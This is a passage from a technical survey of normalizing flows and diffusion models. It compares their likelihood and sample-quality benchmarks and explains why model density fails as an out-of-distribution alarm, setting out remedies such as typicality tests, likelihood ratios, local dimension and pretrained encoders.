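| Jet, coupling flow, 2024 | maximum likelihood, one pass per example, plus pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 1 | 1 | exact | 3.02 | – |
| Improved TarFlow, clean data, 2026 | maximum likelihood, one pass per example | patch by patch in every block | 1 | exact | – | 40.83 |
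| Improved TarFlow, noisy data, 2026 | the same | the same, plus a cleaning step | 1 | exact for the noisy picture only | – | 6.55 |
| VDM, 2021 | regression, one call per example; 10 million steps on 8 GPUs | 206 | 248 | ODE | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| EDM, 2022 | regression, one call per example | 125 | 204 | ODE | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| VDM and EDM merged, 2025 | none beyond the two networks | 169 | 253 | ODE | 2.63 | 2.01 |
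| Flow matching, 2025 | regression, one call per example; about a day on 8 GPUs | 200 | 1,024 | ODE | 3.12 | 2.60 |
| CTM, 2023 | several losses, one of them adversarial | 2 | hundreds | ODE | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| MeanFlow-F2D2, 2025 | three stages; about two days and 5 hours on 8 GPUs | 2 | 2 | predicted, no guarantee | 1.63 (target 3.12) | 2.59 |
| SiD, 2024 | needs a trained diffusion model first | 1 | impossible | none | – | 1.92 |

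Each likelihood call in the ODE rows also includes a backward pass. In a second evaluation with a more efficient solver, EDM reached an FID of 1.97 with only 35 calls.

The BPD column mixes several conventions. CTM scores 2.43 with uniform pixel noise and flipped copies of the training images, while the merged model scores 2.63 with truncated-normal noise and no flipped copies. Zheng and colleagues changed one model's score by 0.21 by changing only the pixel noise, so most of the differences between neighbouring models are too small to rank them. F2D2's 1.63 is an error, since the model learned from a teacher that scores 3.12.

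ImageNet 32×32 has an old and a new version, so BPD scores reported under that name may not be comparable. One diffusion model scores 3.70 BPD on the old version and 3.43 on the new one. Esfandiari and colleagues used the old version.

Call counts are also not comparable between autoregressive flows and the other models. Each sequential step of a TarFlow processes only one patch, so Lu and colleagues count a full sampling pass as roughly one call on average. But their improved TarFlow with 120 million parameters took 129 milliseconds per picture on a GPU, about 60 times as long as BiFlow.

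The newest generators mostly report results on 256×256 ImageNet, where the comparison becomes harder still. Among flows, *SRC-Flow* (2026) reports the best FID there, 1.65. The one-step W-Flow of Han and colleagues reaches 1.29, with sampling about 100 times faster than multi-step diffusion models of similar FID, and one of the multi-step models listed by Lu and colleagues reaches 1.13 with 100 calls. Four differences affect such figures:

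- **Pixels or latent codes.** The flows that work on pixels score between 3.32 and 4.69 in the comparison in *SRC-Flow*, and those that work on latent codes between 1.65 and 4.18. Likelihoods of latent codes also do not belong in a BPD column for pictures.
- **Guidance.** Without it, SRC-Flow's FID is 8.40 instead of 1.65.
- **Model size.** The improved TarFlow of Lu and colleagues goes from 6.83 with 120 million parameters to 4.54 with 690 million.
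- **Which version of a model.** TarFlow itself has an FID of 4.69 in *SRC-Flow* and 5.56 in the table of Lu and colleagues.

The model in *Normalizing Trajectory Models* does not belong in the BPD column because its likelihood is for a whole chain of noisy images. GenEval tests whether images match their text prompts, which neither BPD nor FID measures. The model's four-step version scored 0.82 on GenEval, compared with 0.56 for STARFlow with 256 steps.

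## Why a high density does not mean a familiar input

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models often assign high density to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data. This is a problem for an alarm that trains a density model on normal inputs and flags any input whose density is below a threshold that, say, 95% of held-out normal inputs exceed. Christopher Bishop proposed the idea in 1994 as a check on neural networks. The alarm was expected to work because a density has to integrate to one, so training that raises it around the normal inputs must lower it somewhere else, and OOD inputs ought to fall where it is low.

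### House numbers score higher than the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers in the same 32×32 colour format. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 BPD and the house numbers 2.389, so the model gave the house numbers a log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher per image, although it had not been trained on any. The histograms showed the whole set of house numbers shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers do not explain the result.

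A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes, also assigned higher likelihood to MNIST digits than to FashionMNIST test images. The digits averaged 1.833 bits per dimension (BPD) and the test images 2.958, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. Similarly, a model trained on CelebA faces assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces, and a model trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to both house numbers and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet images. Averaging five separately trained Glows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 BPD.

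Other model families behave the same way. Nalisnick and colleagues saw it in a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports it for diffusion models too. With CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as abnormal, the log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow and 0.064 for a diffusion model. AUROC is the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of one normal and one abnormal input, so random guessing would score 0.5.

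Flagging high densities instead of low ones does not solve the problem. When the models are trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, flagging low densities works almost perfectly (0.987 for the flow and 0.996 for the diffusion model), so flagging high densities would miss nearly all the CIFAR-10 images. *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga, 2026) describes the same problem of high densities for unfamiliar inputs in flows trained on time series.

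### Two calculations with a Gaussian

A perfect model of very simple data already shows the effect. Let the normal inputs be draws from a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 coordinates, and let the model be exactly right:

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖².

For this Gaussian, the squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1 each, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Samples therefore lie close to √3,072, or 55.4, from the origin, and their log-density averages 1,536 nats below the origin's, as stated earlier. Samples almost never fall near the origin because the volume at distance r grows as r to the power 3,071 while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). The product of the two, which determines how likely each distance is, peaks at r² = 3,071. Fewer than one sample in 100 trillion lies within 50 units of the origin.

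Inputs from a different source, a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation, have an average squared length of 768, so their log-density averages only 384 nats below the peak. They score 1,152 nats higher than the normal inputs on average, or 0.54 BPD, which is about half the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. Individual scores vary by about 39 nats for the normal inputs and 10 for the others, so in practice every abnormal input scores higher than every normal one. The alarm therefore has an AUROC of 0, even though the model has no error.

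Researchers agree that samples almost never come from a high-density region if its volume is small enough, but they disagree about why photographs of house numbers fall in such a region.

### Simple images and predictable pixels

Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to pixel statistics. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less in all three colour channels, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 much as the narrow Gaussian sits inside the wide one. They showed that a Glow whose volume change is the same for every input should therefore give SVHN the higher likelihood, using a second-order approximation of the log-density around the shared mean. Their experiments with this restricted Glow agreed. Moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, also raised its likelihood.

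Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, tested how an image's complexity affects its likelihood. They measured complexity by the length of the JPEG2000-compressed file, simplified CIFAR-10 images by averaging neighbouring pixels, and made others more complex by adding noise. Five flow architectures mapped simpler images closer to the origin of the latent space. In the three whose volume term can vary, that term also rose, so both terms of the change-of-variables formula raised the density. Diffusion models follow the same pattern when they assign high densities to smooth cartoons and blurred images.

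Complexity does not fully explain why likelihood fails to detect unfamiliar inputs, because correcting for it can also make detection worse. Kamkari and colleagues tested a score that adds the compressed file size to the log-likelihood. It raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images with a flow trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.063 to 0.835, but lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a flow trained on SVHN from 0.987 to 0.771.

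*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explains why flows assign high density to simple images. In a coupling layer, very negative log-scales α raise the log-determinant, but they also magnify the residual after subtracting the shift μ. They therefore increase the likelihood only where μ, which the layer computes from one half of the pixels, accurately predicts the other half. With the usual checkerboard split, the layer can predict a pixel from its neighbours, and this works as well for an image of a digit as for one of a shirt. The layers therefore learn what images look like in general, but little about the objects in the training images.

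When Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of the picture instead, to remove the neighbouring pixels, the network still reconstructed halves of digits that it could not have guessed. An earlier layer had encoded one half in the other, and a later layer decoded it. Splitting the pixels in ways that made this harder improved the ranking of familiar over unfamiliar images, and so did adding a narrow layer to the network. With a layer of 10 or 50 numbers, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST a much lower likelihood, with no drop on its own data. A flow trained on CelebA with the same change still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

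Flows have enough capacity to assign low likelihood to unfamiliar data. When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to lower the likelihood of a second dataset, they separated the two datasets well. Ordinary maximum likelihood training does not push flows to do this. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another that agrees with it at every training point and takes arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other points. The architecture determines which of these densities the model learns. But Osada and colleagues note that coupling layers can be only part of the cause, since PixelCNN has none and fails in the same way. Both kinds of model predict pixels from neighbouring pixels.

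### The typical set

The first Gaussian calculation suggests a different alarm. Samples have log-densities close to the average, so an input with a far higher value should be as suspicious as one with a far lower value. Information theory calls the inputs near the average the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test:

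1. Average −log p(x) over the training set, as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Average −log p(x) over a batch of M new inputs.
3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than a threshold, which comes from resampling held-out normal data.

The half-width Gaussian fails this test by 1,152 nats, so it would trigger the alarm at once. On real images, the results depend on the pair of datasets. The table shows the share of abnormal batches that the test flagged. The false alarm rate on normal batches was at most 2% for Glow and 3% to 5% for PixelCNN. NotMNIST consists of small pictures of letters.

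| Model and training data | Abnormal data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Most alarms have to check one input at a time, and batches help only if all their inputs come from the same source. Even then, a larger batch doesn't help in the last row, where the letters' likelihoods overlap those of the clothes almost perfectly. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR images likelihoods that overlapped those of CelebA images in the same way.

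Such coincidences are easy to construct. In the earlier example of the perfect Gaussian model, abnormal inputs could have variance 0.5 in half of the coordinates and 1.5 in the other half. Their squared length would still average 3,072, so their log-densities would match those of normal inputs on average and spread only slightly more (44 nats against 39). Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test could reveal much from one input. Yet the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 220 nats, and someone who knew both could tell which one an input came from almost without error.

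Checking the latent point z instead of the density can also miss unfamiliar inputs. A flow should map normal inputs to a radius near 55.4, so an input at another radius looks abnormal. But Osada and colleagues found that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 maps SVHN to about that radius too. They attribute this to low complexity, which pulls inwards images that would otherwise land far outside that radius. Baumgartner and colleagues check more than the radius. Their flow maps a time series to latent points that must follow prescribed dynamics, and a goodness-of-fit test compares a window of these points with the expected distribution. On real data, this test did about as well as established methods, but it needs a window of observations.

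Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that any score that reduces an input to one number fails to distinguish familiar inputs from those of some other distribution. This holds even if the distribution of familiar inputs is known exactly. Suppose we draw samples from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian and, whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, flip the sign of the second. Half the plane is now empty, but the samples' log-densities under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before.

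They also question why the typical set should define normality. Suppose a source emits long strings of digits, each 1 with probability 75%. The all-ones string is the most probable, but the typical set excludes it because typical strings contain about 75% ones. Replacing one typical string with the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. The typical set is therefore not the only small set with high total probability.

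### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from an identity. For inputs from any source Q, scored under a model with density p,

average of log p(x) = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average of −log q(x) under its own density q. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that an alarm needs only the divergence, but the likelihood also contains the entropy of the incoming data. A simple source has low entropy, and that can outweigh a large divergence.

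The half-width Gaussian's entropy is 2,129 nats (3,072 × log 2) lower than that of the normal inputs, and its divergence from the model is 977 nats. The difference between these is the 1,152 nats calculated earlier. This average could still hide a mixture of successes and failures on individual inputs, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound based on the variances. In this example, the bound implies that at least 99.8% of pairs are in the wrong order.

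Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and it reached 2.057 BPD on SVHN test images. That score is the entropy of SVHN plus the model's divergence from it. Since a divergence is never negative, SVHN's entropy is at most 2.057 BPD. The CIFAR-10 model scores 2.389 BPD on SVHN, so at least 0.33 BPD of that, or about 700 nats per picture, is divergence. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers badly, but it still gives them a high likelihood because their entropy is low.

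Subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model r removes the problem on average, because the entropy H(Q) appears in both expected log-likelihoods and cancels. The expected difference is KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p). This cancellation helps explain why likelihood ratios often work better than plain likelihoods.

The identity is always true, but it does not explain why the divergence is so small, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge. If the source of CIFAR-10 never produces house numbers, a perfect model gives them zero density, so the divergence is infinite and no difference in entropy can offset it. Real models give them a high density, so poor fit must be at least part of the explanation.

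### Thin regions

Kamkari and colleagues use geometry to explain how a model can assign a high density to images it never generates. Images fill only a small part of pixel space, close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions. Images of house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals, so their surface has fewer dimensions, and a thin layer around it has a tiny volume.

Suppose a three-dimensional model spreads nearly all its probability over a flat disc of width 1 and thickness ε, and puts a small share δ on a needle of length 1 and thickness ε. The density at the centre of the needle is about δ/ε times the density at the centre of the disc. With ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.0001, the needle is ten times as dense as the disc but receives only one sample in 10,000. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. If an abnormal region is a tenth as wide as the normal region in 100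 directions and the same width in the others, the model can give it a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ and still make it 10¹⁰ times as dense.

This account also explains the asymmetry. If the model gave a high density to a region with more dimensions than the training data, that region would hold a lot of probability, and the model would generate images from it.

To test this, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local dimension around each input from the model itself. For a flow, they count the singular values of the generating map's Jacobian that exceed a cutoff. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to many copies of the input and look at the directions of the scores, which point back towards the surface. They flag an input if either its density or its local dimension is low.

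| Training data, abnormal data | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, both checks | Diffusion, likelihood only | Diffusion, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on house numbers is strong evidence that local dimension provides information that density lacks. The AUROC values somewhat overstate the method's practical performance, because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and an operator without abnormal examples cannot know that pair. Separating faces from CIFAR-10 images remains hard. The dimension estimates for diffusion models also differ widely from those of established methods, so only their ranking is usable.

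### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that images of house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. The true density of these images should be zero, because nobody would expect to draw one from that distribution, however many samples they took. A model that assigns them a positive density therefore has an estimation error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) shows how such errors arise with a one-dimensional example, in which a single Gaussian fitted to data with separate peaks has its highest density where data are rare.

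A model can assign high density to unfamiliar inputs with almost no effect on its test score. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and the model moves 1% of the probability to 100 images that never occur. Each of those 100 images is now about a hundred times as probable as each real one. The average log-likelihood on real images falls by only 0.01 nats, which is far too little to show in a BPD score, and only one sample in a hundred is an image that never occurs. A model can therefore have good samples and a good BPD even though its density is useless for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

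Kamkari and colleagues dispute that poor model fit explains why likelihood fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gives MNIST digits a higher likelihood than it gives its own samples. If we treat the flow as the true distribution, its fit is perfect by definition, yet its likelihood still fails to flag the digits. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also warns against treating failed likelihood tests as proof that a model is badly calibrated.

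Zhang and colleagues answer this kind of argument by pointing out that a flow has a positive density everywhere, so treating it as the true distribution assumes that normal and abnormal inputs overlap. With overlap, no detector can be perfect, and a worse density model can even give a better detector. The researchers showed this by using a trained Glow as the true distribution and CelebA faces as the abnormal inputs. The true density gave an AUROC of 0.96. A second Glow, trained briefly on samples from the first, gave 0.98, although its fit was worse by 0.22 bits per dimension.

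So the dispute is about what counts as the true distribution. The answer matters less for someone who runs an alarm, because the alarm uses only the trained model. Maximum-likelihood training does very little to correct an error that raises the loss on normal data by only 0.01 nats.

### A perfect density in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not reliably detect anomalies. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, so an input that is abnormal in one coordinate system should be abnormal in the other. But by the change-of-variables rule, such a change can alter which inputs have high density.

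For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the natural alarm flags points far from zero, where the density is low. If each point x is instead described by its rank, z = Φ(x), which is the share of the distribution below x, every point has density 1 and the density no longer distinguishes remote points from typical ones. Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinate can make the density at x equal any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. The new coordinate is the integral of p(t)/s(t) from 0 to x, where p is the original density. Its stretch factor is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by that leaves s(x). The table uses s(x) = 1 + x², which makes remote points look the most normal.

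| Point x | Density of x | Density of the rank | Density of the coordinate built from 1 + x² | Ratio to a wider Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 1 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 1 | 10 | 0.055 |

Even a flow that maps its data to a perfect Gaussian may not map abnormal inputs to the low-density regions of that Gaussian. With two or more coordinates, a suitable map can swap a normal point with an abnormal one and leave the whole distribution unchanged.

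Density can mislead an alarm even when nobody has chosen the coordinates to fool it. Pixel values depend on the sensor, the image processing and the resizing method, none of which was chosen to suit an alarm. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which most pixels are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they are spread over a much smaller range of colour values than the black ones, so both have the same density. An alarm that uses the exact density therefore flags only the grey pixels.

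Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model can separate normal from abnormal inputs in any coordinates if the two never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes every density positive everywhere, so any two sources overlap.

That answer is correct, but it changes little in pixel space. Models have reached about 2.5 BPD on CIFAR-10, so its entropy is at most about that. A perfect density for slightly noisy CIFAR-10 pictures would therefore still rank a noisy house number below them on average, if the house number differs from every picture the source could produce by about three noise standard deviations per coordinate. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, that is a difference of three levels out of 256. A perfect model of pixels would probably detect house numbers,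 but no available model is close to perfect in regions without data.

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same stretch factor, which cancels. The last column of the table gives the density of x divided by that of a Gaussian with standard deviation 3, and its values would be the same in any of the three coordinates. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik regard the likelihood ratio as a principled method, not just a fix for the problems with plain density.

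The ratio's weakness is that someone has to choose the second distribution, which amounts to guessing what abnormal inputs look like. The ratio in the table falls steadily with distance from zero, so it flags remote points. On the half-width data from the earlier calculation, nearly every abnormal input would get a more normal score than the real ones. Catching those inputs takes a narrower reference distribution, which would miss the remote points.

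## Setting up a density alarm: space, score and threshold

A plain density alarm also rests on a guess about abnormal inputs, although nobody has to write the guess down. Järve and colleagues bring it into the open with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best possible test between two known distributions. Suppose normal inputs have density p and abnormal inputs have density q. By the lemma, ranking inputs by

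r(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

catches the largest possible share of abnormal inputs at every false-alarm rate. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so no other score has a higher one.

If q is constant, r is a constant divided by p, so flagging low densities ranks inputs in the same order as r. A density alarm is therefore the best possible alarm against abnormal inputs spread evenly over the space. It is also optimal in some other cases, such as when normal and abnormal inputs come from Gaussians with the same centre and the abnormal one is wider. If the abnormal Gaussian is narrower, r rises with p and the density alarm ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order, which is why the half-width Gaussian gave an AUROC of 0.

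### Even in which coordinates?

Whether abnormal inputs are spread evenly depends on how they are described. For example, a sensor reading x might have a natural logarithm that is Gaussian with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.

| Reading | Density of x | Density of log x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

An alarm on x ranks the reading 2 as more suspicious than 0.5, and an alarm on log x ranks them the other way round. The alarm on x is optimal if abnormal readings are spread evenly in x, so that they fall between 1 and 2 as often as between 2 and 3. The alarm on log x is optimal if they are spread evenly in log x, so that they fall between 1 and 2 as often as between 2 and 4. We cannot tell from the normal readings which assumption is true. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example from particle physics in which, after a change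 of variables, the background has no low-density region that would lead a search to the signal.

Setting an alarm on pixel density amounts to assuming that anomalies are drawn evenly from all possible pixel values. Such images look like coloured static, so the alarm is tuned to detect static. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and scored test images altered by 19 kinds of corruption. The log-likelihood detected four kinds of added noise almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.00. Its AUROC was 0.19 for images with reduced contrast and 0.20 for blurred ones, so it usually ranked them as more normal than the originals.

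In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added faint Gaussian noise to images of house numbers, to which a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood than to its own training data. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels, the AUROC for separating the house numbers from CIFAR-10 was close to 1, and the digits were as legible as before.

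Järve and colleagues suspect that a suitable change of space can always spread the abnormal inputs evenly. But finding that space would require knowing where the abnormal inputs lie, and with that knowledge one could compute r directly.

### Choosing the space

A pretrained encoder maps images with similar content to nearby points, so unfamiliar content is more likely to land where the density is low. Two 2025 studies tested this by fitting diffusion models to encoder outputs and computing log-likelihoods with the probability-flow ODE.

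*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet photographs as normal inputs and four other image collections as abnormal ones. It compares the diffusion likelihood with two simpler scores that also need no labels. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the 50th closest training vector. The residual score measures how much of a vector lies outside the main directions in which the training vectors vary. The table gives the average AUROC.

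| Encoder | Its training | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | fill in hidden parts of a picture | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | match different views of a picture | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | similar, on far more pictures | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| ViT | classify labelled pictures | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |

With DINOv2, the diffusion model and nearest neighbours have nearly equal AUROCs, 0.9316 and 0.9310. Replacing MAE with DINOv2 raises the diffusion model's AUROC by 0.29, whereas changing the score on a fixed encoder changes AUROC by less than 0.03. The choice of encoder therefore affects AUROC about ten times as much as the choice of density model.

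With a poor encoder, the likelihood can fail as it does on pixels. With MAE features, the diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414 on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, which is worse than guessing. On five other encoders, all trained with labels, nearest neighbours beat the diffusion model every time, by 0.006 to 0.065. The gaps were largest for convolutional networks, whose vectors have 2,048 or more coordinates. Ding and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for vectors of this size.

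The best encoder also depends on the subject. In a medical test, the normal inputs were images of healthy tissue and the abnormal ones contained tumours. The diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology slides and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. Nearest neighbours scored 0.884 and 0.608 with the same two encoders.

Järve and colleagues computed a diffusion model's likelihood on the features of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained on the normal data. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as abnormal, and 0.731 with the two swapped. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as normal, the likelihood averaged 0.522 against the more similar abnormal datasets, barely above chance (0.5), while a single Gaussian that ignored all correlations between coordinates reached 0.709. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model did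 better than that Gaussian, 0.873 to 0.692.

Even in a good space, a poor density model can weaken detection. Ding and colleagues trained models in the DINOv2 space with randomly chosen depths, learning rates and training times, and those with lower bits per dimension (BPD) on held-out normal vectors detected abnormal inputs better. BPD is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between density models on the same good encoder, but not for choosing between models trained on pixels.

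Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on 59 combinations of encoder and task, in vision and in language. Their simple method is the Mahalanobis distance,

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal vectors. This ranks inputs exactly as the density of a single fitted Gaussian would. The elaborate method was a small diffusion model. With weak encoders, the winner depended on the dataset. As the encoders grew, both methods improved and the gap between them became negligible. With the largest DINOv3 encoder they tested, the diffusion-based score separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.943, on the task where Järve and colleagues got 0.731. The two studies also used different scores, so the encoder may not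 account for the whole difference.

This suggests trying several encoders with a Mahalanobis distance before training any generative model. Different encoders can also be sensitive to different features, such as a change in image quality or a new kind of object. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits a diffusion model to each of several encoders and bases the alarm on the smallest p-value, the share of normal inputs that look at least as odd as the one being tested. Three encoders with a 1% false-alarm rate each can together flag up to 3% of normal inputs.

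### Choosing the score

A trained density model can provide several scores besides the density itself. In the first five rows of the table, a higher score means a more suspicious input. In the last two rows, an input is suspicious if its values are rare among normal inputs, whether they are high or low.

| Score | Formula | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −log p(x) | nothing |
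| Likelihood ratio | log p_ref(x) − log p(x) | a reference model |
| Complexity correction | −L(x) − c(x), with L the log-likelihood and c the compressed file size, both in bits per dimension | a compression program |
| Typicality | \|−log p(x) − H\|, with H the average of −log p on normal data | nothing |
| Denoising loss | average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² at a fixed noise level | a choice of noise level |
| Score–curvature ratio | ‖s‖² ÷ (−tr ∇s), with s the score of the noisy input | a choice of noise level and a one-dimensional density model of the ratios |
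| Path shape | size and rate of change of the network's outputs along the path to noise | a small density model of these numbers |

The complexity correction is a likelihood ratio. A compressor that encodes x in C bits in effect gives it a probability of 2 to the power −C, so the compressor serves as the reference model. PNG gives short codes to simple images, so the corrected score relies on abnormal inputs being simple.

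Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow-matching model per training set and compared several scores on it. The last column shows their own method, which does not use density.

| Normal data | Abnormal data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
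| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The noise test sends the picture back along the flow to its noise point and checks whether the 3,072 coordinates look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic compares the sorted values with the Gaussian curve. The other detects patterns by dividing the standard deviation of the noise point's power spectrum by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is 1 for pure noise and higher when pixels are correlated. The final score is the more extreme of the two statistics, relative to normal data. The test needs one backward solve and no divergence computation. A known weakness is that the network fails to turn large flat backgrounds into proper noise, so some ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also trigger the alarm.

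How well the likelihood ratio works depends on whether the reference suits the abnormal data. Kim and Yoon tested it with ResFlow, another normalizing flow, on ten pairs of datasets. It raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.851 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 0.979 to 0.087 for MNIST against FashionMNIST.

On nine of the ten pairs, a score that uses no density model beat every likelihood-based score in that comparison. It was the cosine similarity between the input's features and those of the closest training image, taken from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison is uneven because the likelihood scores had no access to the pretrained network. Kim and Yoon also used the similarity to set the strength of random noise, then had the flow score only the noise, without the image. This gave an AUROC of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, even though the flow's likelihood depended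 on the input only through the similarity.

The denoising loss avoids the integral, but it can fail for the same reason as the likelihood. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, split the difference between the average losses on abnormal and normal inputs, measured on the estimate of the clean input, into two parts:

loss on abnormal − loss on normal = (U_q − U_p) + (σ⁴/α²) · average ‖∇log p − ∇log q‖².

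U_q and U_p are the errors that an ideal denoiser for each source would make on its own data, and the gradients are those of the noisy densities. The last term is never negative, but the bracket is negative when abnormal inputs are easier to denoise, and it can outweigh the last term. For the half-width Gaussian with α² = σ² = ½, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 per coordinate and the last term is 0.1125. The abnormal inputs therefore have a lower loss (0.3125) than the normal ones (0.5), so the alarm rates them as more normal.

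Javid and colleagues therefore add a measure of how strongly an inner layer of the denoiser reacts to small changes in the input. They choose the layer that best separates normal pictures from rotated and flipped copies, so they need no abnormal examples. The combination raised average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest competing methods and ran more than 30 times faster than the best of them on the main benchmark.

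Järve and colleagues compute the denoising loss only at the noisiest level, once for each of the classifier's five most likely classes. They turn the five losses into shares that add up to 1 and use the largest as the measure of normality. This gave 0.809 on the 200-class ImageNet data, where their likelihood had averaged 0.522.

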